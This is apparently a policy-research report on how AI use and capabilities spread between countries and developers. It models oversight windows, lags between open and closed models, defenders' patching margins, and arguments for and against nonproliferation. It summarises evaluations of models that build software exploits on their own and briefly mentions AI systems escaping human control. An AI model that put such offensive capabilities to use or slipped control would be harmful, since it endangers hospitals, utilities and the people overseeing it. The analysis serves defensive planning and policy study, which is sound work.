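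Generative AI's reliance on existing infrastructure also limits how far its use can spread. Microsoft counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI. Liu and Wang found that less than half of ChatGPT's traffic came from mobile devices, compared with over 80% for Google, and that ChatGPT's traffic fell by about 40% at weekends. So in 2024 people mostly used it at a desk for work or study, which favoured countries with many office jobs and computers. Generative AI spread quickly because it relied on older technologies, but it also inherited the gaps in how intensively different countries use them.

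### Visits per dollar and visits per person

Estimates of how intensively poorer countries use AI depend heavily on whether total use is divided by GDP or by population. In March 2024, people in India made 260 million visits to ChatGPT, about 54% of the American total. India's economy was 14% the size of America's, so its use per dollar of GDP was nearly four times as high. But India has over four times as many people, so its use per person was about an eighth of the American level.

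The Philippines is a more extreme case. Its GDP is 1.4% of America's and its traffic is nearly 20% of America's, so it has about 14 times as much use per dollar of GDP as the United States. However, Filipinos made fewer visits per internet user that month than Americans did, 1.18 compared with 1.54.

Because the historical studies scale use by GDP, a simple version of their method would suggest that some developing countries use AI far more intensively than rich ones, as it did for mobile networks. The arithmetic would be correct, but the result would be a poor measure of how much a typical person uses AI. The number of potential attackers would depend more on the total number of capable users, and India ranked second in the world by total traffic.

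Liu and Wang's data come from Semrush, a web analytics company that estimates website visits and assigns them to countries by internet address. The estimates leave out people who use a model through other companies' software, and they miss most Chinese use. Semrush recorded 1.5 million visits in March 2024 to Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but Baidu reported 200 million users for it the following month.

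### The gap between North and South

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who asked a chatbot one question therefore counts the same as a programmer who ran AI agents throughout the period. Microsoft estimates this share using anonymised usage records from its own software, which it adjusts for differences in operating systems and devices, among other things.

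The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | South as a share of North |
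|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft says the gap is widening and that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast as in the South in the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0). Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South, so the South is keeping pace proportionally but not catching up.

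In the second quarter of 2026, usage in the South was more than a year behind the North, which had already passed the South's 16.2% by the first half of 2025. The lag can be at most about three and a half years, the time from ChatGPT's launch to that quarter. If use in the North rose in a straight line from the launch to the first reading, it reached 16.2% around July 2024, which makes the lag roughly 22 months. Nearly all of this lag reflects low uptake, including among people who are not online, because the technology arrived almost everywhere at the same time.

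The South's 56% is not directly comparable to the average intensity of 53% that Fink and colleagues found for developing economies, though the numbers are close. Theirs compares amounts of use after adjusting for income and adoption date, while Microsoft's compares how many people used AI at all, and the two cover different groups of countries. The general pattern is still similar, because with generative AI, as with many earlier technologies, early arrival did not bring equal use.

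### Use at work and hours of use

Surveys of workers rank countries differently than Microsoft does. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compare the United States with Europe in *Mind the Gap*. Their St. Louis Fed summary, also titled *Mind the Gap* (2026), reports that 43.0% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026. In the six European countries surveyed, the share ranged from 25.6% in Italy to 36.3% in Britain.

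France was one of the six, so its share was below the American one. Yet Microsoft's figures for the same quarter put AI users at 47.8% of the working-age population in France and 31.3% in the United States. Greater use at home in France might explain part of this reversal, but not all of it. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so if 43% of them use AI at work, they make up about 30% of the working-age population. Microsoft's total would then leave almost nobody who uses AI only for study or at home. Either the survey's figure is too high or Microsoft's is too low. Comparisons between countries are therefore safest within one source, and even then the ranking may depend on the method.

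Bick and colleagues also asked how long people use AI. American workers spent 5.2% of all work hours using it, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The share of workers who use AI was about 84% as high in Britain as in the United States, but the share of hours was only about half as high, so the average British user spent about 60% as much time on AI as the average American user. If users in poor countries also spend less time on AI than users in rich ones, Microsoft's 56% understates the gap in how much people use AI.

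Bick and colleagues attribute an important share of the gaps between countries to differences in their workforces and the kinds of firms that employ them. Use is also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. These are correlations, but they fit the older finding that organisations often need to change before they benefit from a technology.

Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* summarises the Anthropic Economic Index, which compares use of Anthropic's Claude models across places. Claude use per person also rises strongly with national income, and is unusually high in Israel, Singapore, the United States and Canada. The index covers only Anthropic's products, so it would understate AI use in a country whose people prefer a cheaper rival. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has a similar measure, messages sent per person, but it covers only personal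 accounts and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Typical firms and heavy users

Differences in use between organisations with access to the same models can be larger than those between countries. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by how many tokens (pieces of words) its models produce per active user. The top tenth of firms had 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June.

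Part of this growth comes from users moving from chatting to delegating tasks. An agent that spends an hour writing and testing code produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, and Codex accounted for 64% of business customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are also a poor measure of value. It also ranks firms anew each month by the same quantity it then compares, so the top tenth may include different firms each month.

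An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, reported a difference of 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025. It measured "intelligence" per worker, so the 3.5 is not comparable with the 2.6 and the 8.3. Both editions show the heaviest users moving further ahead.

### No sign yet of convergence

Sources differ on adoption levels, but most show little sign that low-adoption countries are catching up. Imas reports little convergence in Claude use up to February 2026, and Bick and colleagues find that countries with high early adoption have tended to pull further ahead since 2023. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), an update of the World Bank study, finds that GDP per person strongly predicts growth in adoption. These results are compatible with the early surge in middle-income countries, because a country can generate a lot of traffic even if most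 of its people never use a chatbot.

The gap between countries in Microsoft's measure will probably narrow eventually, since no country can go above 100% and the leader, the United Arab Emirates, had 70.1% of working-age people using generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. As with mobile coverage, this narrowing would show only that people everywhere had tried AI, not that they used it equally. The gap in hours or tokens has no such limit in sight.

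### When a few users carry most of the risk

Whether low national use of AI limits danger depends on how many people a given harm requires. A small skilled group can build an exploit and break into a company even where few others use AI. Low use is more likely to limit harms such as defrauding thousands of people a day for months or reading a whole population's messages, because these require an organisation that uses AI routinely.

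For attacks that a small group can carry out, a simple model separates ordinary users from skilled attackers:

expected serious attacks per year = *N*ₒ*p*ₒ + *N*ₛ*p*ₛ

There are *N*ₒ ordinary users, and each has a chance *p*ₒ of causing a serious attack in a year. *N*ₛ and *p*ₛ are the same quantities for skilled attackers. In the made-up example below, *p*ₒ is 1 in 100 million and *p*ₛ is 1 in 1,000. Ordinary users spend an hour a week on AI and skilled attackers spend 40.

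| | Low-use country | High-use country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Ordinary users | 1 million | 5 million |
| Skilled attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Total hours of use per week | 1,004,000 | 5,004,000 |
| Expected attacks per year by ordinary users | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Expected attacks per year by skilled attackers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total expected attacks per year | 0.11 | 0.15 |

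The low-use country has 20% as much AI use as the high-use country but 73% as much risk. Its 100 skilled attackers account for 0.4% of its hours of AI use and 91% of its expected attacks, so doubling ordinary use there would raise the risk by only 9%.

The result depends on both countries having the same number of skilled attackers. If the number were proportional to average use, the low-use country would have 20 of them, and its risk would fall to 0.03, or 20% of the other country's. Most countries probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Figures on average use are not enough to determine where, because they do not measure how many users are skilled or what they intend.

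Some evidence suggests that access to AI helps capable people more. Imas describes an experiment in which Otis and co-authors gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor built on GPT-4. On average it had no effect. Revenue rose by over 15% for owners who had been doing well and fell by about 8% for those who had been doing badly, apparently because the weaker group asked for help with harder problems. In studies where researchers set the task, less experienced workers usually gained more. But attackers have to choose their own tasks, as the Kenyan owners did, so the Kenyan experiment is the closer comparison, even though running a business differs from hacking.

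The available counts would also miss many of the users who matter most. Web traffic and company account data cover people who use a developer's own service, so they would not include a group that runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on rented chips.

### Harms that need an organisation

Low intensity is more reassuring about harms that require sustained use by many people. A large fraud operation needs staff, payment channels and a way to check the AI's work, and its leaders have to get people to use the new tools. Legitimate companies also struggle to get employees to use new tools. Imas cites a study by Chen and Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, which found that only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought them. A government that wants to use AI for surveillance would face similar delays, especially if its officials have little experience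 with computers.

Two things weaken this protection. A criminal organisation can be far ahead of the country around it in using AI, just as OpenAI's heaviest business users are far ahead of typical ones. Agents may also reduce the number of people an operation needs. Since February 2026, weekly Codex users have increased 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in recruitment, probably from small bases, and most employees in these fields are not programmers. If agents can take over the routine work of a fraud operation, a small group may be able to cause some harms that now require an organisation.

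### Organisations that use little AI and defend themselves slowly

Low use can also increase danger, because organisations that use AI least may be slow to defend themselves with it. Health care ranks sixth or seventh of eight industries on each of OpenAI's four measures of business use. The EU's 2025 survey of about 157,000 firms in 32 countries, which Bick and colleagues use, found that on average 20% used at least one AI technology. The share was over 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden but under 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania.

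Small firms are probably further behind. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that American public companies that bought OpenAI's business products had more assets and employees than those that did not. Even the smaller public companies are large compared with a local clinic or water utility. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, cites OECD data showing that the share of firms using AI in member countries rose from 14.2% in 2024 to over 20% in 2025, with low rates in construction and warehousing.

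Using little AI does not by itself make an organisation slow to fix security flaws. A shortage of staff or money could cause both. OpenAI writes that the bottleneck in security is acting on what AI finds, including deciding which flaws are real and testing and installing fixes. The slow patching of flaws that Mythos Preview found in 2026 supports this. A hospital that buys an AI scanner but has nobody to install updates would know about more of its weaknesses but be little better protected.

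Some defences reach organisations that use no AI. When Mozilla uses a model to find flaws in Firefox, a clinic that uses Firefox benefits as soon as its browser updates. Organisations without AI agents also avoid the risks of giving agents access to their systems, risks that OpenAI warns about. The most exposed organisations are likely to be those with old or specialised equipment that does not update automatically, such as the hospital scanners that only their manufacturers could update in 2017.

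A country gains little safety from its own people's low use of AI, because a group in a country where use is high can still break into its hospitals' computers. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, skills, management and institutions among the reasons why developing countries use less AI. Most of these weaknesses would also slow down a security team responding to an attack.

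## How the cases compare and how long oversight windows last

The technologies in these cases took from days to more than 80 years to spread. Part of that range comes from measuring different things, so the table separates the time until the first follower from the time until wide availability.

| What spread | Start date | Time to first follower | Time to wide availability | Main brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
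| 31 civilian technologies | Invention | About 1 year for the telephone, in a fast country | 41 years to the average country | Money and missing infrastructure |
| Nuclear weapons | First test, July 1945 | 4 years | Not reached after 81 years | Physical material, then political choice |
| EternalBlue | NSA has the tool, by early 2012 | Unknown | More than 5 years | Secrecy |
| GPT-2 | Announcement, February 2019 | About 6 months | About 6 months | Money and skill |
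| Abilities of leading closed AI models | Public release | Varies | 3 to 8 months | Money, skill and developers' choice to publish |
| Autonomous exploit-building (Claude Mythos) | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | Weeks, or about 4 months | Just under 5 months | Skill and Anthropic's choice to withhold |
| Use of ChatGPT | Launch, 30 November 2022 | Days | 16 months at most | Existing infrastructure |

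It is hard to say when another company first matched Claude Mythos. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. GPT-5.5 came out that month but scored below the strongest Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly caught up by August. Other companies made bolder claims. According to SC Magazine UK, a Chinese founder described his firm's multi-agent system as "China's version of Mythos". A forecaster who accepted every such claim would conclude that competitors catch up within weeks.

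The oversight window stayed open after OpenAI released its closed models and ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. ChatGPT's spread to almost every country did not end an oversight window, because OpenAI could still close any account.

### Which brakes apply to AI

Physical material, money, skill, secrecy, political choice and a lack of existing infrastructure each slowed the spread of at least one technology in the table. An attacker who uses AI can face these obstacles at three stages, but can skip the first if someone else publishes a model.

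| Brake | Training a frontier model | Running a downloaded model | Carrying out an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical material | Strong: many advanced chips | Moderate: about 20 large chips for the biggest models | Very weak |
| Money | Strong | Weak: chips are for rent by the hour | Weak: about $1,000 of computing for a browser exploit, after costly preparation |
| Skill | Strong | Moderate | Moderate and falling, since the model supplies some of it |
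| Secrecy | Moderate: rivals must rediscover methods | None | None: secrecy helps the attacker |
| Political choice | Strong: export controls, decisions to publish | Weak: a host can refuse a customer | Moderate: fear of arrest or retaliation |
| Existing infrastructure | Moderate: few countries have enough data centres and power | Weak | None: the targets are already online |

These ratings are judgements, but the barriers to spread clearly weaken from left to right. Training a model requires chips somewhat as building a bomb requires enriched uranium, but this requirement slows spread only until somebody publishes a trained model.

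Skill is the hardest brake to rate for attacks. The best evidence comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

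In July 2026, an attacker using the best open model still needed considerable skill. GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits on its own, followed about a month after the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. A skill requirement like this can ease much faster than a uranium shortage.

### The first of many followers

An average lag says little about the first follower. Suppose that 20 followers are each capable of acquiring a technology, that they work independently, and that each one's waiting time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 41 years. Under that distribution, a follower that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of success every year, however long it has been trying. The chance that one follower is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*t*/41), so the chance that all 20 are still waiting is

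P(no follower by year *t*) = (e^(−*t*/41))²⁰ = e^(−20*t*/41)

This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 41/20, or about 2 years. On the same assumptions, half the followers have the technology after about 28 years, and the last gets it after about 148 years on average. All three figures are compatible with an average lag of 41 years.

The nuclear record allows a rough check. Among the 30 states able to make bomb material, the average wait to build a weapon comes to 216 years after correcting for states that never built one. Dividing that by 30 predicts that the first follower would take about 7 years, and the Soviet Union took 4.

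*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same mathematics to one actor with several routes to a capability, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release. The routes' rates add up. If independent development would take 10 years on average, distillation 4 years and waiting for someone else's release 1 year, the combined rate is 0.1 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.35 a year, and the expected wait is about 9 months. Blocking the slowest route would add less than a month.

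As Commey acknowledges, the independence assumption rules out common shocks. A shared obstacle delays the first follower. If all 20 followers must wait 20 years for the same export ban to end, and then each needs another 21 years on average, the mean is still 41 years but the first follower arrives after about 21. A shared source speeds up the others. If the first follower publishes its model, the other 19 can download it, and all of them have the capability after about 2 years.

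The 2-year figure also depends on the exponential distribution, which allows success on the first day, though no real development project achieves that. If the 20 independent waits instead followed a bell curve around 41 years with a standard deviation of 10, the first follower would take about 22 years, so the 2-year figure is probably too short for anything that takes a long time to build.

The open–closed lag is the time until the first of several followers publishes a model that matches the closed one. If four companies would each take 16 months on average to do this, the first would publish after about 4 months. If two of them stopped publishing, the expected wait would double to 8 months, even though nobody's research had slowed.

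### How much of the window defenders can use

The oversight window opens when a capability first exists, but governments and software makers can't respond until they learn of it. The usable part of the window, and the margin left once defences are ready, are

usable window = date of first uncontrolled availability − date overseers learn of the capability

margin = usable window − time to evaluate − time to put defences in place

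Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that governments' ability to limit harm depends on how long a capability takes to spread to malicious or irresponsible actors after its developer discloses it to them. At the time, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that developers used internally.

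In the worked example, an open model matches a closed one 4 to 7 months after the closed model's release, the range AISI measured for hacking. Overseers learn of the capability on release day and take a month to evaluate it. Some results can come sooner. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights, but they had run only a selection of tests. The patching times are assumptions. The shortest is close to the two-week average for patching serious bugs in Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, and the longest represents equipment that only its manufacturer can update.

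| Time to patch | Margin, 4-month lag | Margin, 7-month lag | 4-month lag, 3 months' earlier notice | 7-month lag, 3 months' earlier notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | −3 months | 0 | 0 | 3 months |
| 12 months | −9 months | −6 months | −6 months | −3 months |

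A negative margin means attackers have an uncontrolled model before the defence is in place. Three months' notice before release adds as much to the margin as lengthening the lag by three months, and it doesn't require rivals to slow down. Such notice is feasible, since OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, but it helps only the people who receive it. Evaluation and patching can also overlap, as they did when Glasswing partners fixed bugs while still searching for more, which adds up to a month to the margins.

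A single patching time hides the difference between organisations that update overnight and those that take years. Commey treats the time to deploy a defence as random, and asks how likely a defender is to finish before the model's public release and before a sophisticated attacker gets an equivalent by another route:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's rate of deployment (one divided by the average deployment time), λ is the attacker's rate of acquisition, and τ is the time until public release. The table is for an attacker who would need 12 months on average without the release. The first two results columns are for the 4- and 7-month lags after a month of evaluation, and the third adds three months' notice to the 7-month lag.

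| Defender's average time to deploy | 3 months until release | 6 months | 9 months | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 3 months | 57% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 39% | 50% |

Defenders who need a year on average succeed in only half of cases even if the developer never releases the model, because the attacker's other routes are just as fast. Extending the time until release from 3 to 9 months raises their chance of success from 20% to 39%. Cutting their average deployment time to 3 months would raise it to 57%, even with release still at 3 months. With these inputs, slow organisations therefore gain more from faster patching than from a long delay in release.

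### What a lag of months is worth in capability

A lag of 4 to 7 months leaves a larger capability gap when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time an expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in 4 months and 2.8 in 7.

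Leaving any one model out of the calculation gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates differ more, partly because they cover different periods, tasks or success rates.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 4 months | Growth over 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
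| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| METR, software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| February trend made 60% steeper | 2.9 months | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |

The last row is an illustration based on AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis of how results change when models can use more compute on each task. The 4.7-month estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found that with 50 million, the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper. It didn't give a new doubling time in months, and none of its blog posts up to late October focused on a newer estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also well above the February trend, so 4.7 months is probably too long a doubling time for 2026.

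A model's token limit also changes what it can do. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks they could complete from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold gain is larger than any gain in the table from waiting 4 to 7 months. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. An overseer who tests with a low limit could therefore recognise a dangerous capability months late, and an attacker with an older model can make up some of the gap with newer models by using more tokens.

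Open models have also improved quickly at long attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one such test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 had done so by the summer.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The economist Li Gan models how a follower catches up with a leader whose work it can learn from. In simplified form, the equation in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is

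follower's progress per month = *a* + δ*G*

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that closes each month through knowledge from the leader. While the leader keeps advancing, the gap stays wide and the follower has plenty to learn. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower slows down. Starting from a gap *G*₀, it draws level after

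*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*)/δ

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This simple version reproduces that result with a δ of about 13% a month. The share of the gap that remains is 59% three months after the halt, 31% after six months and 12% after nine. In the full model, where growing computing power and better AI speed up research, δ is 10.6%.

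The same equation applies to a fixed dangerous capability. A follower that keeps pace with the leader reaches the leader's present level in six months if the leader continues to advance, and in 12 months if the leader stops. In this model, progress at the frontier shortens the oversight window for earlier capabilities.

The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates δ to fit them. The estimate that knowledge from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress depends on the same two numbers. In the simple version, that share is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. The follower takes longer than the lag to catch a halted leader for any positive δ, but this result depends on the form of the equation, and no frontier developer has stopped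 for long enough to test it.

If two countries pause while computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it started. If computing power doubles every six months, catching up would take 12 months for a follower that started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In the paper's example, the two countries can sustain an agreement until month 18.9, but that date also depends on invented values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs. Halving the monitoring cost moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

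### What could lengthen or shorten the lags

More expensive training would delay followers that work alone. At the rates training costs have fallen, doubling the leader's spending relative to a follower's budget adds between 3.5 and 8 months to that follower's wait. More secrecy, if effective, would also delay followers. In Gan's full model, halving the share of the gap that closes each month lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Both results depend on the model's assumed starting values.

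Fewer open releases could have a larger effect, as in the example of the four companies. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts saw a possible change in China's rules for open models. By December, Z.ai and Moonshot had published stronger models.

Withholding a closed model prevents rivals from training on its answers, but if the developer also keeps the model secret, overseers learn of the capability later. Suppose a laboratory says nothing about a model for six months, and a competitor releases an equivalent open model after five. Overseers then first learn of the capability from the open release, so the usable window is zero.

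Distillation shortens the lag, though perhaps less for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits. Hacking skill may transfer less well because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a follower fewer answers to copy.

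AI that assists with research could shorten the time followers lag behind the leader even if the capability gap stays the same. A follower whose models handle tasks half as long as the leader's is one doubling behind, or 4.7 months at AISI's February rate. If AI doubled everyone's speed of progress, the same follower would be 2.35 months behind. If only the leader sped up, because its best models were closed, the capability gap would widen. But followers can also use published models in their research. With a lag of 2.35 months, a month of evaluation and two weeks of patching would leave defenders less than a month to spare.

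## What the lags imply for nonproliferation

Open-weight models have matched closed ones after three to eight months. Governments can try to lengthen that interval or prepare for when it ends, and writers on AI policy disagree about how much effort to put into each. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast a capability gets cheaper, how fast attackers adopt it, and how fast everyone else can respond.

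### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that terrorists will attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that only strict, indefinite nonproliferation can prevent disaster. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She argues that AI is similar because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls on a fixed capability would therefore become more invasive and less effective over time.

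She would use the adaptation buffer to build defences instead. To defend against hacking, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. For engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

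Toner's plan may need more time than the buffer provides, because a government can't retrain the staff of every water utility in five months. She concedes that the buffer could be too short, for instance if new techniques suddenly made existing public models much better at hacking. Z.ai has since done roughly that by making GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2.

She also supports some delay, such as keeping new frontier models private at first, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two. Her objection doesn't extend to rules aimed at the frontier. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they can't stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

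### An attack on a power grid

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same falling costs. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, so rules about who may develop or obtain a capability would have to cover more and more actors.

The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. It divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it succeeds.

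One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance could mean international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software, and sharing warnings between operators. Remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and regular drills in restarting the grid.

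These measures multiply:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The numbers below are invented. In the last row, avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one factor.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers have the model | 20 | 10% | $50 million | $100 million |
| After they have it | 60 | 20% | $50 million | $600 million |
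| After adaptation | 30 | 10% | $25 million | $75 million |

Halving only one factor would leave a loss of $300 million, but halving all three would bring the loss below its original level, even though attackers would keep the model.

The example also shows the value of delay. If adaptation takes a year and attackers get the model immediately, they cause $500 million of extra losses before the defences are ready. The extra losses fall to $250 million if attackers get it after six months, and to zero if they get it after a year. Without any adaptation, a six-month delay still saves $250 million, but the extra losses then continue indefinitely at $500 million a year. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, to give society more time.

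It is unclear whether anyone could halve these factors, and the paper makes no claim about the merits of particular measures. Prosecution may not deter terrorists well, because small groups have less to fear from retaliation than governments do. Adaptation can also be very slow, as when societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The paper describes adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring the results. If each cycle takes longer than the open–closed lag, attackers will have each new model before defenders have finished preparing for it.

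### Slow firms and fast attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through that slow process. Their case against restriction rests on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

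Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because the delays that hold back AI's economic effects also hold back security improvements at hospitals, schools and small utilities. The NHS, for example, was slow to patch its systems before the WannaCry attack. Resilience, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, depends on these organisations changing faster than they usually do.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly that many defences don't require every organisation to change. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving up a password. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so a safeguard inside the model will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and operating systems can catch the attack later, whichever model wrote the message. A few large companies maintain most of these defences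 and can update them for everyone.

Critics make three main arguments against nonproliferation. First, AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so restrictions can delay access by a few months at most. Second, nonproliferation creates a single point of failure, because a society that has relied on keeping a model secret is exposed if the weights leak. Third, enforcement tends to expand, so a government that starts by restricting chips may go on to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and then what researchers may publish. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

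Encryption is a favourable precedent because it mostly protects people. A model that builds exploits helps attackers directly, so comparing it to encryption assumes that defenders benefit more, which is the point in question. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a closer precedent, automated bug-finding tools, which have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools were freely available, and defenders made them part of routine testing. But an expert usually has to turn the crashes these tools find into attacks, and GLM-5.3 can do much of that work itself.

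The essay says the transition may not be smooth, as when early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. It calls American export controls on chips a modest measure and says testing models before release could give defenders time. It also says governments neglect resilience because a president can restrict a company by order, while better security in thousands of hospitals needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

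### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the case for nonproliferation that Toner was answering. They don't expect to keep advanced AI from rival great powers, which they think will deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments should deny them the means. The strategy has three layers:

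- Chips: sellers would need a licence that records each advanced chip's location and owner, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. Chips could also report their rough location and stop working if someone moved them without permission.
- Weights: developers would protect their models well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not the most capable states. Closing off all espionage could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.
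- Access: developers would check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test the safeguards.

The strategy treats computing power as the best measure of what a model can do. That works at the frontier, but a fixed capability needs less computing every year. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that language models' efficiency doubles about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13. Suppose that a rule covers all training runs above some threshold, and that a dangerous capability now needs ten times that much computing. It will fall below the threshold after

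8.4 × log₂(10) ≈ 28 months

or after 18 to 43 months across the range. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold and supervise more and more small developers, most of them harmless.

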